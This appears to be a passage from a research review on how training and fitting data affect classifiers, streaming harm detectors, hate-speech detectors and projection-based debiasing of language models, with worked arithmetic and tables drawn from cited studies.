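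Natural text isn't inherently hard to classify. When Checkervarty trained the same kind of probe on the test datasets themselves, which included medical notes and chatbot conversations, the AUC was about 0.98 for each of the three concepts. Even a badly diluted signal may be recoverable. One probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) missed 88% of requests for help with cyberattacks inside very long prompts, but only about 1% after training on long prompts. The probes in both studies read every token, whereas the GPT-2 classifier had only the final context embedding, so a weak signal limits it more.

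### Labels taken from single words

Some of the natural contexts must be mislabeled, since their labels come from a list of 500 words that merely lean towards one group.

Random label errors can't explain the whole drop. Suppose the classifier trained on templates is really right about 91.4% of natural contexts too, and that wrong labels and wrong answers are both spread randomly across the other two classes. About 43% of the labels would have to be wrong to bring its measured accuracy down to 53.6%. With that many wrong labels, even a perfect classifier would score only 57%, but the classifier trained on the full mixture reached 63.7%.

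A classifier can learn labeling errors that follow a rule. The natural training and test contexts got their labels from the same word list, so a classifier trained on natural contexts can learn that "king" and "rangers" count as male, which no template would teach it. Some of the 10.1 points it gained may therefore come from learning the list rather than from getting better at telling contexts about men from contexts about women.

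### Topic mixed up with group

Natural contexts have topics, and those topics correlate with groups. The male list contains football coaches and a film director, and the female list contains "ballerina" and "actress". A classifier trained on natural contexts can score well by recognising sport or ballet. It would then do worse on templates, which have no topic, and its answer would stay the same when someone changes "he" to "she" in a passage about football.

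A classifier trained only on templates cannot have learned topics from them, but topics can still affect its answers. An and colleagues fitted a gender direction on Wikipedia sentences and then examined names in prompts that mention an occupation. The name's representation moved towards the female end after a mostly female occupation such as nursing, and towards the male end after a mostly male one. The shift was largest for ambiguous names. A passage about a male nurse could therefore end up closer to the passages about women than its pronouns would suggest.

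In most natural text, the topic probably agrees with the stereotype, so topic should help a classifier more often than it misleads one. Topic is therefore a better explanation for the gain from natural training data than for the original drop.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

In the toy model, the missing classifier, trained only on natural contexts, would show whether the limit is 69.1% or 84.1%. With GPT-2, a high score would be harder to interpret because part of it could come from topics and the word list.

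A researcher could test the weak-signal explanation by matching the length of templates to that of natural text. This would mean keeping the template's ending but moving the group word away from it, as in "The woman, who had come to the town a few weeks before the flood, worked as". If the template classifier fails on such sentences, distance matters. If it succeeds, the unfamiliar frames of natural text are a likelier cause. The reverse test would cut natural contexts off two words after the group word.

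To match the vocabulary, the researcher would keep only natural contexts that contain one of the twenty template words. This removes the names and topic words, so a label means the same thing in both kinds of text. A large rise in accuracy would show that the word list caused much of the drop.

Human annotation would show how many of the existing labels are wrong. Annotators should see the same truncated text as the classifier and be allowed to answer "cannot tell". The share of "cannot tell" answers would also show how often truncation removed the evidence for a label.

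To test whether the classifier relies on topic rather than gender, it would be enough to swap the group word in each natural context and count how often the classifier's answer changes. The answer should nearly always change if the classifier relies on gender, and seldom if it relies on topic. An even smaller experiment could test the threshold by keeping the direction learned from templates and refitting only the cut-off points between classes on a few dozen natural contexts. Any gain would then come from the threshold alone.

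## What does training on partial sentences add?

The best-performing training set in the GPT-2 experiment contained partial sentences as well as templates and natural contexts. Liang and colleagues added partial sentences because a language model writes one word at a time, so its context is nearly always unfinished. Their debiasing method relies on a classifier before every new word, but a classifier trained on whole sentences is trained only on context embeddings from the ends of sentences. Templates such as "The woman worked as" are also unfinished, but they do little to fill this gap because they all break off a few words after the group word.

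Mid-sentence accuracy matters because an early biased word can affect what follows. When Liang and colleagues corrected the first sensitive word in a generated text, the rest showed much less bias even without further correction.

### One sentence, prefix by prefix

One natural sentence in their dataset, a line from *Friends*, reads "that's the kind of strength that I want in the woman I love". Its counterfactual version has "man" instead of "woman". A prefix is a piece that starts at the first word, so this 13-word sentence has 13 prefixes, counting the whole sentence. Four of them show what changes along the way:

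| Prefix | Group known? | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| that's the kind of | no | strength |
| that's the kind of strength that I want in the | no | woman |
| that's the kind of strength that I want in the woman | yes | I |
| the whole sentence | yes | none |

"Strength", a stereotypically male word, comes fifth, and the group word comes eleventh. Both versions of the sentence are still identical when the model predicts "strength", so local bias is zero. The stereotype can affect the eleventh word if "strength" makes "man" more likely than "woman", but a test that swaps the group word and compares what follows will not detect this. The order is reversed in "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", where the group word comes second and the stereotyped word comes last.

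The label "female" is correct for the whole sentence, but ten of its prefixes end before "woman". If every prefix gets the sentence's label, those ten are labeled female, and the same ten are labeled male in the counterfactual version. A classifier can beat chance on such prefixes only by using words that tend to go with one group, such as "strength". It would then be learning the stereotype, and a debiasing method built on it could remove ordinary meaning along with gender.

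### Prefixes and random pieces

Liang and colleagues describe choosing the partial sentences in the GPT-2 experiment at random, so a piece could start mid-sentence, such as "strength that I want in the". GPT-2 would never have only those words as context while writing the full sentence. Its embedding at each word depends on all the words before it, so cutting off the beginning changes the embedding. Prefixes, which keep the beginning, avoid this problem. They also take less compute, since one pass over a sentence gives the embeddings of all its prefixes.

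The choice also affects how many labels still have a group word to support them. A 13-word sentence has 13 prefixes but 91 possible unbroken pieces (13 × 14 / 2). If all pieces are equally likely, the shares that contain the group word are:

| Position of the group word | Prefixes | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 14% |
| 7th | 54% | 54% |
| 11th | 23% | 36% |

Prefixes do much better when the sentence opens with the person it is about, and random pieces do somewhat better when the group word comes late.

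### The gain in the GPT-2 experiment

Adding partial sentences to the training data raised accuracy by 2.1 points on partial sentences and by 2.5 points on natural contexts. If the mismatch had been lowering the classifier's accuracy, the gain should have been larger on partial sentences. Even before the addition, the classifier was only 0.8 points less accurate on partial sentences than on natural contexts, perhaps because the natural contexts were themselves pieces of sentences.

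Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, they may come from having more training data. Liang and colleagues give this as a second reason for adding partial sentences, at least for religion, where natural contexts were scarce. They also tried datasets of 3,000 to 7,500 contexts and settled on 6,000, so adding more data may have stopped helping by that point, but they don't report the accuracy at each size. A fairer comparison would add partial sentences to one training set and the same number of new whole sentences to another. It would also report accuracy separately for partial sentences that end before the group word and those that include it.

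### What label should a prefix have?

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, deliberately gave each prefix the label of its finished text. Their method steers a language model towards text with a chosen attribute, such as formality. They tested it on poetry, topics and translation, not on social bias. Every prefix of a training text becomes a separate example, and the classifier learns to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. The method then adjusts the probabilities of the 200 likeliest next words:

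P(word | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text so far and word) · P(word | text so far).

Suppose the model gives "want" a probability of 0.6 and "prefer" 0.4, and the classifier predicts a formal sentence with probability 0.2 after "want" and 0.8 after "prefer". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.12 for "want" and 0.32 for "prefer". These become 0.27 and 0.73 when rescaled to add up to 1, so "prefer" is now the more likely word.

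Inherited labels suit this purpose. If a prefix occurs in 100 training texts and 60 of those texts are formal, the classifier should learn a probability of 60%, which is the right forecast. The training texts must resemble what the model will write, so for poetry and topics Yang and Klein used 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 itself.

The method completed 44% of Shakespeare's couplets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for a rival method, PPLM. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM's classifiers failed because they use GPT-2's last hidden layer, where information about metre and rhyme may be hard to extract. The group classifier also uses the last layer. Yang and Klein's main experiments don't include a classifier trained only on finished texts, so it's unclear how much training on prefixes contributed.

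In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) object to moderation training that gives partial responses the label of the full response. If a harmful response begins with "I" or "The", that harmless opener is labeled unsafe. With enough data this should partly average out, because the same openers also begin harmless responses. Longer prefixes seem a bigger problem, since most occur in only one training text and so have only one label.

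StreamGuard labels a prefix by its likely continuations. Four language models each write four continuations, a separate detector scores all 16, and the average becomes the label. "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high harm score even though it contains no instructions yet. The alternative is a boundary label, which counts a prefix as safe until the first harmful token and unsafe from then on. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-by-token detector in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), learned from boundary labels.

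Boundary labels seem better for a group classifier. If most continuations of "that's the kind of strength that I want in the" mention a man, a forecast would label the prefix as male, based only on the models' stereotype. A boundary label would put the prefix in a "no group yet" class. Adding boundary labels would take almost no extra work in the GPT-2 experiment, because the researchers labelled sentences by their group-linked words and so knew where those words were. Forecasts make more sense for a bias detector, which may need to stop a text before it becomes biased.

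### Detectors that read text as a model writes it

The best measurements of the mismatch come from moderation models that check a reply while another model is still writing it. These models detect harmful content in general, such as instructions for crime. Some of their data includes hate speech, but none of the accuracy figures below is for detecting social bias.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on whole responses and then ran them on every prefix of new responses. A response counted as harmful once the number of harmful verdicts reached a limit they chose between 1 and 10. They compared these detectors with a monitor trained on labels for both individual tokens and whole responses. The comparison uses macro-F1 scores out of 100.

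| Base model | Trained on whole responses, tested on complete text | Trained on whole responses, tested on partial text | Trained with token labels, tested on partial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The detectors trained on whole responses scored 7 to 14 points lower on partial text, almost entirely because of false alarms. The 1.5B detector flagged 2% of harmless responses when run on the complete text and 21% when run on the text as it grew. It caught about 98% of harmful responses either way.

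Some of those false alarms probably come from repeated checking. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a whole response as unsafe if it triggers a single alarm at any point. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 checks would flag 63% of harmless responses. The real effect is smaller because successive prefixes overlap heavily, and Li and colleagues reduced it further by requiring up to ten harmful verdicts. The GPT-2 experiment checked each piece only once, which may be another reason its gap was so small.

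To label the tokens, Li and colleagues had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. The monitor needed only the first 18% of a response on average. Its training objective also differs from those of the other detectors, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. When the researchers set the weight of the token labels to zero, false alarms became frequent again, which suggests that the labels had prevented many of them.

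In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test by removing the partial examples from the training data. Their detector checks a reply after each sentence. Its training set has 62,000 full and partial conversations, and each partial conversation has its own label of safe, uncertain or unsafe instead of inheriting the full conversation's label. The figures are percentages of unsafe responses detected.

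| Test set and training data | Within one sentence | Within two | Within four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, whole responses only | 53.9 | 61.3 | 70.8 |
| WildGuardTest, whole and partial | 83.5 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| StreamSafe, whole responses only | 49.9 | 66.9 | 91.3 |
| StreamSafe, whole and partial | 54.6 | 89.8 | 96.3 |

These gains are far larger than those in the GPT-2 experiment, but here the partial examples also add training data. Yu and colleagues argue that the detector did not simply become more prone to raising alarms, because the gains persist at later sentences, but a detector more prone to raising alarms would also catch more at later sentences. The false-positive rate of the version trained only on whole responses would help settle this, but they report that rate only for the finished detector, where it averages 7.4%. The detector also reads the user's request, so it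 may raise an alarm because the question is dangerous, before the reply contains anything harmful, much as a group classifier may predict gender from the topic.

With suitable training, a detector that reads partial text can score almost as well as one that reads the whole response. StreamGuard scored an average F1 of 81.9 while reading responses token by token, compared with 83.6 for the best detector that waits for the complete response. Kavumba and colleagues also varied how many prefixes of each response they labelled, and F1 stayed between 81.1 and 82.0. How they labelled each prefix mattered more. When they used its worst continuation instead of the average, the share of harmful responses in which the detector stepped in on time rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but F1 fell to 79.0 and false alarms on a set of harmless responses rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

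Other recent detectors are closer in design to the group classifier. *PGuard* (2026) evaluates the text so far from the same hidden state that the model uses to predict the next token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with labels for whole responses only and refines them into token-level targets during training. Its detector also selects which layers to read for each prefix, since a fixed layer can miss relevant signals.

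### Methods aimed at social bias

In *BiasFilter*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) address social bias with a reward model trained on whole responses but used to score unfinished ones. They generated 30,000 responses to templated prompts and had GPT-4 rate how stereotyped each one was. They then trained the reward model on pairs of more and less biased responses. During generation, the reward model scores several candidates every 128 tokens, and the method drops those with the lowest scores. The reward is a weighted sum over tokens, so the reward model can score a prefix even though it never trained on one as a separate example.

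The method still reduced bias. For continuations written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gender bias score fell from 15.8 to 9.3, though in conversations the age score barely changed, from 19.4 to 19.1. GPT-4 rated both the training and the test responses, so some of the improvement may be specific to how GPT-4 rates bias. The reward model also picks the final answer from the finished candidates, so the reduction could come partly from that choice. The bias scores that Cheng and colleagues report before and after filtering don't show how accurately the reward model scores unfinished text.

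In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, Raheem (2026) uses a separate model to score candidate tokens for fairness and fluency during open-ended generation. A gate limits scoring to potentially biased words. This saves computation and means the scoring model seldom rates a prefix like "that's the kind of", which contains nothing to judge yet.

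## Do mixed training sets improve detectors of biased text?

Adding natural contexts to templates improved the GPT-2 group classifier on natural contexts. Mixed training data helps less reliably with bias detectors, which judge the text itself instead of identifying a group. The best-known early attempt used natural text for training and templates for testing.

### A toxicity classifier that reacted to group names

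In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, studied a classifier that scored Wikipedia discussion comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a conversation. The classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

They traced the problem to the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in their held-out sample, then roughly 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The word was therefore a useful shortcut for a classifier trained on this data.

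To weaken the shortcut, the researchers added 4,620 non-toxic passages containing the affected words to the 127,820 labelled comments. For each word, they added enough to bring the share of toxic text back to the average for comments of that length. They assumed the passages were non-toxic because they came from Wikipedia articles, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. They trained a control classifier with 4,620 random article passages instead. The bias test used 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made from templates such as "I hate all [group]" and "I am a [group] person, ask me anything".

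| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on held-out comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Spread of false positive rates on templates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Spread of false negative rates on templates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The spread is the sum of the distances between each group word's error rate and the overall rate. With about 50 words, the sum for a single run can't exceed 50, so the published figures are presumably totals over each classifier's ten training runs. If so, the words' false positive rates differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the correction and 10 to 11 points after it. Adding random passages brought no improvement, so the gain came from the choice of text rather than the extra data.

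Neither test could show whether the classifier now treated real comments about gay people better. The held-out comments had the same imbalance as the training data, so a classifier that used "gay" as a sign of toxicity was often right. Only about 160 of the 31,866 comments would have contained the word. The templates reveal when a classifier relies on the word in this way, but they are short, unambiguous sentences that name the group. Rewording them can also change the score. A real comment may be long or sarcastic, or it may discuss same-sex marriage without using any word on the list.

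### The same correction on real comments

The Jigsaw team later built the missing test in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and had crowd workers rate their toxicity. For 450,000 of these, workers also recorded which groups the comment referred to, regardless of wording. The team then compared the first version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, with the sixth, which included the correction.

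One measure is the probability that a harmless text about a group gets a lower toxicity score than a toxic text from the rest of the data. On templates, this probability rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The starting value of 0.43 means that the first version usually scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without the word.

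The sixth version also did better for most groups on real comments of under 100 characters. Results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added the most text at short lengths, where the imbalance was greatest, and longer comments had already shown less bias, so it is unclear whether the correction failed on longer comments or there was less bias to correct. Even among short comments, results did not improve for some groups, such as black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no non-toxic text.

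The groups with the worst problem in the templates tended to be the same ones as in real comments. But both versions showed more bias overall on the real comments. This comparison is weaker evidence about cause than the original experiment, because two releases of a product may differ in more than the added data.

### Using a biased statement and mentioning it

A detector can also go wrong when a text repeats a prejudice in order to reject it. "All Muslims are terrorists" uses a biased statement, while "The notion that all Muslims are terrorists is a harmful stereotype" only mentions it. Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues at IBM describe this use-mention problem in *When in Doubt, Cascade* (2024). Their BERT-based detector of social bias flagged many harmless replies from Llama-2-Chat, a large share of which began with words like "It is not accurate to say that" before repeating a stereotype.

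The training data, drawn from four human-curated datasets, may have encouraged this error, much as the Wikipedia comments had. The IBM researchers used only those of Borkan and colleagues' comments that were rated as attacks on a group. They added a general collection of newsgroup posts to increase the share of harmless text. If harmless training texts seldom discuss a group, a detector can learn that naming one is a sign of bias. A third dataset was meant to separate harmful intent from the mention of a group, but it evidently did not prevent the problem.

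The researchers then had Mixtral, an open language model, write pairs of biased and unbiased statements about roughly 50 kinds of prejudice. For testing, they used 5,198 pairs from two other datasets. Each pair contains a hateful statement and a reply that argues against it. Every reply counts as a mention, so flagging one is a false alarm. The figures are percentages.

| Training data | False alarms | Missed hateful statements | Average error |
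|---|---|---|---|
| Human-curated (27,113 texts) | 82.4 | 5.0 | 43.7 |
| Synthetic (1,050) | 43.3 | 9.4 | 26.3 |
| Synthetic (189,669) | 36.6 | 4.1 | 20.4 |
| Mixed: human-curated plus about 1,050 synthetic | 70.6 | 4.0 | 37.3 |
| Two detectors in sequence: human-curated, then synthetic (1,050) | 35.3 | 13.5 | 24.4 |
| Two detectors in sequence: human-curated, then synthetic (189,669) | 32.7 | 8.3 | 20.5 |

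In the sequence, the second detector classifies only the texts that the first one flagged, labeling each as a use or a mention. It can remove flags but not add them, so the sequence cannot produce more false alarms or fewer misses than the first detector alone.

With the same small amount of synthetic text, training a detector on a mixed set lowered the false alarm rate by 12 percentage points without raising the miss rate. Running two detectors lowered the false alarm rate by 47 points but raised the miss rate from 5.0% to 13.5%. The mixed detector still flagged seven in ten replies that argued against prejudice, so it would be hard to use in practice.

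The evidence for the sequence is weaker when synthetic text is plentiful. Nagireddy and colleagues give its average error as 19.8%, but the two error rates they report for it average 20.5%, which is no better than the synthetic-only detector. On a smaller test of 180 texts, the sequence had an average error of 32.8%, compared with 28.9% for the synthetic-only detector.

They did not try a mixture with a large synthetic share. Their test also suits the synthetic data, since both consist of prejudiced statements paired with fairer ones. They don't report how well the synthetic-only detector works on the ordinary posts in the human-curated datasets, where it might well do worse.

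### Natural, synthetic and mixed training on unseen data

Early studies disagreed about whether synthetic text helps. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Wullach, Adler and Minkov, 2021) reported large gains in hate speech detection from adding generated tweets to training data, but *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2023) found the benefit unreliable.

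*Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers used three open language models to paraphrase 30,132 posts from Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus of Twitter, YouTube and Reddit posts. They then trained detectors on the posts, the paraphrases or both. Two of the three test sets came from other sources. One contains tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, and the other, HateCheck, contains examples designed to expose detectors' weaknesses. The scores here are macro-F1, and the paraphrases are those by Mixtral.

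| Training source | Held-out posts from the same corpus | Tweets from another dataset | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Synthetic | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Mixed | 0.811 | 0.593 | 0.619 |

Mixing preserved the score on the original corpus. It also achieved roughly half of the synthetic detector's gain on the tweets and over four-fifths of its gain on HateCheck, so leaving out the natural posts worked better for unseen text than mixing them in. The detectors ranked in the same order with the other two paraphrasing models.

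In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took detectors already trained on human-written text and trained them further on 67,452 synthetic examples. Eight language models wrote these examples, which are short monologues about 34 groups in the voices of invented speakers, many of them modelled on people who had written hateful posts on the forum 4chan. The detectors were tested on three sets of natural posts and a fourth set, from *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), of text by six language models. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, before and after the synthetic training.

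| Detector | HateXplain (natural) | Davidson (natural) | Measuring Hate Speech (natural) | HateBench (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 63.5 → 65.0 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 71.8 → 70.8 | 75.4 → 86.8 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 63.7 → 65.7 | 71.9 → 74.6 | 71.8 → 69.2 | 78.1 → 87.1 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 72.4 → 69.2 | 82.3 → 81.3 | 66.7 → 70.8 | 79.4 → 87.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 71.7 → 74.1 | 90.8 → 84.6 | 68.8 → 70.1 | 82.7 → 87.1 |
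| Llama-3.1-8B, a general model | 69.3 → 77.1 | 74.4 → 82.6 | 60.8 → 68.0 | 78.3 → 85.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3, synthetic training only | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 88.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report that all four existing detectors improved on average. Most of the improvement came from HateBench, where they gained a mean of 8.3 points, compared with 0.5 on the three natural test sets. Cardiff-RoBERTa lost 0.8 points on the natural sets, mainly because its score fell on Davidson. It was originally trained on 13 hate speech datasets, and if Davidson was one of them, its starting score there was probably inflated.

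Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly more on natural posts (a mean of 7.7 points) than on HateBench (7.5). DeBERTa-v3, which was trained without human-written hate speech data, scored about as well on natural posts as some of the existing detectors. Models therefore learn something from synthetic text that carries over to natural posts, but a detector trained on natural text seems to have learned most of it already. Some of Llama's gain may come from learning to answer the yes-or-no question in the expected way.

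### How much of each source

The overall proportion of added text is a poor guide to its effect. The chosen Wikipedia passages made up about 3.5% of Dixon and colleagues' final training set and cut the spread of false positives by 29%. Most false alarms remained after training on the IBM mixture, although synthetic statements made up a similar share of it, about 3.7%.

A likely reason is that the additions had to outweigh different amounts of contrary evidence. Only about 640 of the original Wikipedia comments contained "gay", so a few hundred harmless passages could change what the word predicted. The IBM datasets consisted largely of material about prejudice, so about 1,050 new statements had to offset thousands of texts that named a group and were labeled harmful. The proportion that matters is probably the new examples' share of all texts containing the misleading cue, which neither study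 reports in full.

Variety also matters, as it did for the probes in Checkervarty's experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 on synthetic sets and averaged its F1 over the four test sets. With 2,000 examples, it scored 64.5 when one model had written about one group, and 72.6 when eight models had written about all 34. With 10,000 examples by one model about five groups, it scored 72.4, about the same as with the more varied set, which was a fifth of the size.

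Large amounts of generated text can also be no better than crude edits. *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) added up to 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 natural ones. Macro-F1 rose from 0.773 to between 0.774 and 0.801, depending on the language model and method. Randomly replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words in the original posts gave 0.799 and the highest F1 for the hateful class. Repeating the original posts unchanged did not improve macro-F1, so the small changes in wording were useful. However, these tests used held-out posts from the same corpus, where more varied language helps less.

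### Who labelled the added text

Text added to a training set needs labels, and few of these studies had people label every example. Dixon and colleagues inferred the labels from the text's source. In the IBM data, each label records whether Mixtral was asked for a biased or an unbiased statement.

Casula and colleagues gave each paraphrase the label of the original post. They also tried a common safeguard, discarding paraphrases when a detector trained on the natural posts disagreed with the label. This removed around nine in ten of the hateful paraphrases and eliminated most of the gain on unseen data. The mixed detector's score on the tweets fell from 0.593 to 0.527, close to the 0.507 of the detector trained on natural posts alone. Such a filter keeps the examples that the old detector already gets right, so the new detector has little to learn from them.

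The discarded labels were not necessarily correct. When Casula and colleagues examined paraphrases by hand, they found a very different balance of hateful and harmless text, and fewer mentions of particular groups. The language models had probably toned down many of the hateful posts. A detector trained on mild text labelled "hateful" will tend to flag more text. This would help on the tweets, because their annotators marked offensive content, which is a broader category than hate. Part of the apparent gain in generalization may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging text. Reporting AUC as well as F1 would help to separate this effect from better generalization.

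Zhang and colleagues labelled a text hateful if at least four of six automatic judges classified it that way. These labels matched the majority label from three human annotators on 87% of a sample of 400 texts, and on 98% of the texts where all three annotators agreed. They chose the threshold of four because it worked best on HateXplain, so that test set was not entirely independent of the training labels.

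### Whether the test resembles the added text

Many studies that add training data test detectors only on a held-out part of the original dataset. *ToxiGAN* (2026), for example, replaces half of the natural training data with synthetic text and tests on a tenth of the same dataset. Such a test favours detectors that rely on patterns specific to the original data, including its shortcuts. In Casula and colleagues' comparison, synthetic-only training would have ranked last on such a test, although it did best on both unseen datasets.

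A synthetic test set has the opposite weakness, because it favors detectors fitted to the way language models write. It may also go out of date, since Shen and colleagues found that detectors did worse on hate speech from newer versions of language models.

Matching the topics is more useful, because moderators often know which topics are causing trouble. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 examples about six recent targets of hate, including mask-wearing, vaccines and the US Capitol riot, and tested on an existing benchmark covering the same six. Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 rose from 61.1 to 72.7 and LFTW-RoBERTa's from 63.2 to 69.9. The much larger general set had barely changed either detector's average on natural posts. Because the researchers took the topics from the benchmark, these gains apply to detectors whose builders know which topics to expect, and are little evidence about topics nobody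 has anticipated.

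## How does the choice of fitting sentences affect debiasing by projection?

Projection debiasing uses a set of fitting sentences about different groups to estimate which directions to remove, and it doesn't require retraining the model. If those sentences are templates, the estimated directions may be wrong for natural text. Most of the work on this question dates from 2020 to 2022 and uses GPT-2, BERT and the older model ELMo. Natural fitting sentences did somewhat better than templates, but the evidence is thin because nearly all the published scores come from templates or from sentences that people wrote specially for a test.

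### What a wrong direction does

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one for group and one for content. The true group direction is (1, 0), and a sentence about a woman has the representation (3, 1). Removing the true direction would give (0, 1), which leaves only the content.

Now suppose the fitting sentences give an estimated direction of (0.8, 0.6), which is about 37° off. Projection takes two steps:

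1. Measure how far the representation lies along the estimated direction: 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.
2. Subtract that much of the direction: (3, 1) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8).

A fifth of the group signal survives (0.6 out of 3), and the content value has changed from 1 to −0.8.

The projection moves the counterfactual sentence about a man from (−3, 1) to (−1.56, 2.08). The two sentences had the same content value before the projection, but their values are now −0.8 and 2.08. The distance between them has shrunk only from 6 to 3.6, so 60% of the group difference remains, and most of it is now in the content coordinate. In general, an error of θ leaves a share sin θ of the distance between the two versions, which is 17% for an error of 10° and 87% for 60°.

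### SENT-DEBIAS: principal components of natural sentences

Liang and colleagues published SENT-DEBIAS in 2020 as a sentence-level version of an earlier method for word vectors. It has four steps:

1. List words that differ only in group, such as "father" and "mother". They used ten pairs for gender and six triples for religion, such as "rabbi", "priest" and "imam".
2. Find natural sentences containing these words in the five corpora, and swap in the counterpart to make the other version.
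3. Turn every version into a vector, subtract the average of each pair or triple so that the shared topic cancels out, and run a principal component analysis. This finds the directions along which the remaining differences are largest.
4. Subtract those directions from any new representation h. If v₁ to v_k are the directions, the result is h − Σ (h · v_j) v_j.

The formula printed for the third step subtracts each group's average instead of each pair's. This would remove the average difference between the groups, which the method is meant to find. The same team's 2021 paper gives the pairwise version, so the printed formula is probably a notation error.

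The method assumes that the same set of directions encodes gender in every sentence, from "The boy is coding" to "The girls at the playground". If so, more varied fitting sentences should give a better estimate of those directions, because the quirks of individual sentences average out.

Liang and colleagues tested this on BERT by fitting one version of the method on simple templates such as "This is [word]" and another on natural sentences. They measured bias as the average absolute effect size across six SEAT tests for gender. It was 0.354 before debiasing, 0.298 with templates and 0.256 with natural sentences. Averaging the vectors of individually debiased words increased measured bias to 0.861.

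The template version did worse even though it was fitted on sentences much like those in SEAT, which also consists of templates. But the gap of 0.042 is small. It adds up to 0.25 across the six tests, and a single test can change by more than that. The test linking words such as "he" and "she" to career and family went from 0.108 to −0.437, a stronger association in the opposite direction. The template version probably also used far fewer sentences, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of naturalness from that of quantity.

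The benefit of the natural version was also uneven across models. These are the average sizes of the six effects, calculated from the individual results:

| Model | Before | After SENT-DEBIAS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.354 | 0.256 |
| BERT fine-tuned on film-review sentiment | 0.291 | 0.212 |
| BERT fine-tuned on judging grammar | 0.181 | 0.218 |
| BERT fine-tuned on matching questions to answers | 0.365 | 0.322 |
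| ELMo | 0.345 | 0.333 |

The average rose for the grammar model and barely changed for ELMo. Debiasing also lowered accuracy somewhat. BERT's score fell from 92.7 to 89.1 on film-review sentiment and from 57.6 to 55.4 on grammar. One likely reason is that Liang and colleagues applied the projection to every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning. They could not find a reliable way to identify the sentences that should be neutral.

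### More sentences and more sources

Two further experiments varied the natural sentences themselves, using the fine-tuned versions of BERT.

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues divided 13,750 Wikipedia sentences into five equal parts and fitted the debiasing method on every possible combination of parts. SEAT effects tended to fall as the number of sentences grew, although for the question-answering model the improvement soon levelled off.

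In the other experiment, the total stayed at 1,080 sentences, drawn from one, two, three or four of the corpora (Wikipedia, Reddit, film reviews and spoken video reviews). The effects again tended to fall as the number of sources rose. This is the better evidence that variety matters, because the amount of text did not change.

Liang and colleagues also found that results became more stable with more text and, for the question-answering model, with more sources. Some of that stability follows from the design, because larger combinations of the five parts overlap. The five single parts share no sentences, but any two of the five possible sets of four parts have three parts in common, so their results are bound to be similar. With all five parts there is only one combination, so there is no variation to measure.

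Both experiments show that fitting on natural sentences can lower scores on a template test. Neither measured bias on natural sentences, so they don't show whether the directions were any better for ordinary text.

### INLP: train a classifier, remove what it uses, repeat

Principal components are the directions of greatest spread, which need not be the most useful ones for telling groups apart. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier choose the directions instead. Their method is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

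1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the representation.
2. Project every representation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where its weights give zero. For a single weight vector w of length 1, this means replacing x with x − (w · x) w, the same subtraction as in the two-dimensional example.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and remove the directions it uses.
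4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest group.

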